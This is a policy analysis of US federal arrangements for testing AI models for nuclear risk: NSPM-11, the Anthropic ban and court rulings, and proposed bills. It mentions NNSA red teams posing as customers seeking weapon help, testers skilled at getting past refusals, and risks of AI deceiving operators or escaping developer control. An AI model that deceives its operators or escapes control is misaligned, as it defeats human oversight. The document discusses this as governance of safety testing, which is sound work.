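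A model that was excellent at nuclear engineering but mediocre at hacking would fall outside this scheme. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both, so the government will probably get most of the models the NNSA would want to test. But the NNSA would still need the NSA or the developer to give it access. The 2024 memorandum allowed 30 days for an initial nuclear evaluation, so the NNSA would have to start on the first day, while the NSA was still running its own tests. The White House has not published the finished framework, so it is unclear whether it provides for this.

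The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres with cyber expertise, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. It argues that the cost would be manageable because these centres already have secure buildings and government contracts.

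The NNSA has a similar double role in testing AI models for nuclear risk, since it writes the questions and grades the answers. The same remedy would be harder to apply because the only laboratories that know enough about weapon design to check its work, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are the NNSA's own.

### What NSPM-11 contains

On 5 June 2026, three days after the cyber order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced Biden's. It rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The text the White House published does not contain the words "nuclear" or "radiological", and it assigns no agency to test whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon or a dirty bomb.

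The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new memorandum justifies replacing Biden's by saying that it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint has much to do with testing AI models for nuclear risk. Most likely, the drafters wanted to replace the memorandum for other reasons, and the testing duty ended as a result. They may instead have moved the duty to the classified annex, which was due by 3 September.

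The Secretary of Energy still has several jobs under NSPM-11. By 3 September, the Secretary was to help the White House write a roadmap for giving security agencies enough computing power, including high-security facilities and an "AI test range". By 3 October, the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies were to start exchanging AI models and data across their secure networks. The Secretary must also develop ways to use AI in national security work through the Genesis Mission.

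Any of this could make it easier to test AI models for nuclear risk. Getting a model onto an approved machine is one of the slowest steps in a classified test, and a shared collection of models might shorten it. But NSPM-11 describes the exchanges as serving "mission applications", which suggests that the agencies will share models to use them rather than to test them.

NSPM-11 also directs the Secretary of Energy, along with defence and intelligence officials, to form partnerships with willing AI companies by 3 October. The partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft and from "malicious distillation", which means using one model's answers to train a copy. This instruction is separate from the old nuclear duty, although the partnerships may include "joint AI red-team exercises". The red team would normally play a thief trying to get into the company's systems, whereas in the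 NNSA's tests of Claude it played a customer who wanted help with a weapon. The two sides could agree to do both, since the list of activities only covers what partnerships may include.

NSPM-11 also uses "testing" in a different sense. It calls for AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for tests to confirm that they are. A model could do well on all four and still give accurate help with weapon design whenever its user asked. The memorandum assigns the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard test methods, and gives the Energy Department no role in that work.

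In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the change separately. Nguyen, a former NSA official, contrasts Biden's voluntary testing through NIST with Trump's approach, which brings testing inside the security agencies. This fairly describes most testing, but a security agency was already testing models for nuclear risk under Biden. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in policy for the national security agencies. This seems right about the rules for military use of AI but wrong about the NNSA, which lost its only public presidential instruction to test AI models.

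### What the Energy Department can still do

The NNSA can test a model without a presidential memorandum. NSPM-11 leaves in place any authority an agency has by law. The Atomic Energy Act makes the Energy Department responsible for controlling Restricted Data, and Congress gave the NNSA its nonproliferation mission. Checking whether a commercial chatbot can produce weapon designs falls under both responsibilities. The rescission therefore does not imply that testing stopped.

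The department's agreement with Commerce, which runs until August 2029, also still gives the department the lead. The agreement is older than Biden's memorandum, so it seems very unlikely to count as guidance "associated" with the memorandum. Though not binding, the agreement is now probably the clearest public document that assigns the testing to an agency.

The department's budget plans for 2027 still include evaluations of frontier models. Less than four weeks after the rescission, the NNSA announced a cloud system for Secret/Restricted Data, which removes one of the obstacles to asking a model secret questions about weapon design.

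As far as the public can tell, the department is no longer required to test AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. A future head of the NNSA who was short of staff could let the testing lapse without missing a published deadline or having to explain why to the president. The classified annex could have restored the requirement, perhaps in more detail than before, but there seems to be no public confirmation that the White House finished the annex or that it mentions nuclear risk.

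### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic, the NNSA's best-known testing partner, had already fallen out with the government by the time Trump rescinded the memorandum. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that officials normally apply to foreign adversaries and that could stop military suppliers from working with it.

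The part of the dispute that involved nuclear weapons was about missile defence. Salem cites a Washington Post report that the talks broke down over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. Nothing suggests that either side was unhappy with the NNSA's tests.

The NNSA still had to respond. A spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of Anthropic's technology. The word "uses" matters more for the tests than "contracts", because a company that volunteers its model for a safety test may not be selling the government anything. Someone trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude is plainly using it. But the purpose of the tests is to find out whether Claude is dangerous, and a government that distrusts Anthropic has more reason to do that. A ban on government use is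 a poor reason to stop testing a model that millions of other people can still use.

The order also affected the weapons laboratories' ordinary work. Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. Hegseth had also announced that no contractor doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Contractors run the national laboratories, many of which do work for the Pentagon. In *Can your lab still use Claude?*, Buntz (2026) described federally funded laboratories as unsure whether they could keep using the model without endangering their government work.

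### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked both the Pentagon's label and Trump's order to all agencies (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). In her ruling, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin called the measures "likely unlawful". Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond. Lin also mentioned the harm to the public if people became afraid to discuss AI safety openly.

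According to the law firm Jones Walker (2026), Lin thought Anthropic would probably win on three grounds: retaliation for protected speech, denial of due process, and breaches of the law on how agencies make decisions. The injunction took effect on 2 April, so Trump's order had applied for about five weeks. The government appealed.

A second case, in Washington, concerned a different statute that the Pentagon had used to apply the same label. On 8 April an appeals court there declined to suspend the label while it reviewed the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The broader ban remained blocked. Because the NNSA is part of the Energy Department, Lin's ruling on the president's order mattered more to the agency than the Pentagon's label did, though the label could still worry the contractors who run its laboratories.

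Lin's order, which the Energy Department posted on its website, "restores the status quo" and leaves agencies free to do anything they could lawfully have done before the ban. It does not require anyone to work with Anthropic. Lin wrote, for example, that the Pentagon did not have to use the company's products. By the same reasoning, in April 2026 the NNSA could resume testing Claude or choose, for ordinary reasons, to test other models instead.

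### Whether the NNSA still tests Claude

Nobody has said publicly which it chose. The NNSA's March email to Salem appears to be its last public comment on Anthropic, and the company's later system cards do not mention the partnership. Klare wrote in September that many federal agencies still used Claude in some way despite the ban, but this is very weak evidence about one secret programme.

NSPM-11 requires the heads of agencies that run national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz write in their introduction that this is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute. But agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, and the White House lists "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible reasons. They must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within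 30 days. The Energy Department could therefore use a waiver to keep a testing agreement with Anthropic even if it ended its other contracts with the company. A year is enough to test several models, though NSPM-11 does not specify whether an agency head can renew a waiver.

If the tests did stop, the NNSA lost access to the developer it knew best. It would still have its question sets, its testers and their knowledge of how to get past refusals, which it could use on other models, starting with open-weight ones. Closed models from other companies may also have become easier for it to obtain. The White House reports that in May 2026 eight leading AI companies agreed to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement is for using the models rather than testing them, and military networks are separate from the NNSA's, but a company that has installed its model on one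 classified system should find it easier to install it on another.

Anthropic would probably have lost more, because only the NNSA can update the list of warning signs with what the government has learned since 2025. Anthropic runs its own nuclear classifier, so a federal ban could not switch the classifier off.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Because a president can withdraw a directive with a signature, some members of Congress have proposed putting AI testing into law. An early attempt, the Department of Energy AI Act of July 2024, would have required the department to evaluate AI risks as part of a programme costing $2.4 billion a year for five years. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Department of Energy AI Act*.

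Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much tougher bill on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that triggered reporting under the 2023 order. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

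Developers of covered models would have to take part and, on request, give the Secretary the model's code, training data and parameters. Nobody could release a covered model, including an open-weight one, without complying. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. Both of Biden's directives left open how to test a model whose developer refuses to cooperate, and these requirements would solve that problem.

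The programme would offer classified testing by red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors", and would try to arrange independent assessments by outsiders with security clearances. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found in its model. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a recommendation for a permanent system of federal oversight, and then update it at least once a year. The programme would also have to propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence, with nationalization as one option. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

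To release a model under the bill, a developer must participate in testing and hand over what the Secretary asks for, but the model does not have to pass the tests. A developer could legally release a model even if testers found that it gave excellent advice on weapon design. The senators seem to have intended this, since one of the bill's stated purposes is to collect evidence for later regulation. That evidence would at least reach Congress, whereas the nuclear assessments under the 2024 memorandum went to the president.

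The bill also does not mention nuclear weapons or the NNSA. Its list of dangers includes "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary or terrorist group. The department could read that phrase as covering help with a bomb, but it could equally mean turning the AI system itself into a weapon. The other dangers include loss of human control, AI systems that deceive their operators, threats to infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. Weapon designers have no special knowledge of most of these. If the department had to test for all of them without more money and staff from Congress, it might give nuclear risk less attention than it did under the memorandum.

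*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, argues that the risks of AI are growing "unchecked and underreported" and that the programme would make developers more open about them. The White House, by contrast, warned that regulation in general could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). FedScoop contrasted the bill with Trump's move away from Biden's emphasis on safety.

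The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Proposals for the next Congress

Democrats take over the majority in January. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, is already asking for federal AI safety standards, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework in October 2026. It sets out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026) and gives the federal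 government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Much of the argument over such proposals is about state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it overrode state AI laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute asks for binding federal standards and mandatory independent evaluations, with states free to add their own rules. The dispute matters less for testing AI models for nuclear risk than for most AI policy, since the Atomic Energy Act may already bar states from regulating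 much of the subject.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the confidential draft. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine frontier models and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

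But the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As Politico describes it, the government could not use this power to stop a model for helping people build nuclear weapons or dirty bombs. The omission is surprising because Anthropic is the only company publicly known to have let the NNSA test its models for those dangers. But it matches the company's own rules, which dropped their separate threshold for nuclear weapons in 2026. Anthropic may also think existing nuclear law is enough, although that law gives the government no clear way to stop a release.

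*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal from November with no named author, comes closer to restoring a nuclear role for the Energy Department. It would have NIST, the department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and a plan for implementing them.

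Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their buildings and systems, much as inspectors do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would check safeguards during development and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. Further rules would apply to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to test it independently and disclose known risks, and could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious ones.

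The document is an outline rather than a bill, and it does not give the examiners a budget or specify which agency would employ them. Companies would probably object to permanent inspectors with access to their most valuable property, and supporters of the administration's approach would object to the delay. The proposal's answer is that the country already accepts such controls for nuclear material and dangerous pathogens.

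That comparison is of limited help because AI models have no equivalent of a facility's stock of radioactive material. The Energy Department can sort its nuclear facilities into hazard categories largely by measuring that stock, whereas a model has to be tested before anyone can assign it a level. The proposal calls for checking its levels against real incidents, but there is no public case of a model giving significant help to a nuclear weapons programme. The levels for nuclear risk would therefore have to rest on expert judgement and secret tests, and the agencies could probably publish them only in vague terms.

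The same secrecy would hinder the examiners, who would need Q clearances and approved computers to judge a model's answers about weapon design. An ordinary AI company's office does not have these. The practical solution would be for the examiners to assess most dangers on site and for the NNSA to test a copy of the model for nuclear dangers. A law could require this in a few sentences by naming the NNSA as the tester, obliging developers to supply the model, and having the agency report its findings to the congressional committees that already receive classified nuclear information. No proposal published so far does all three.
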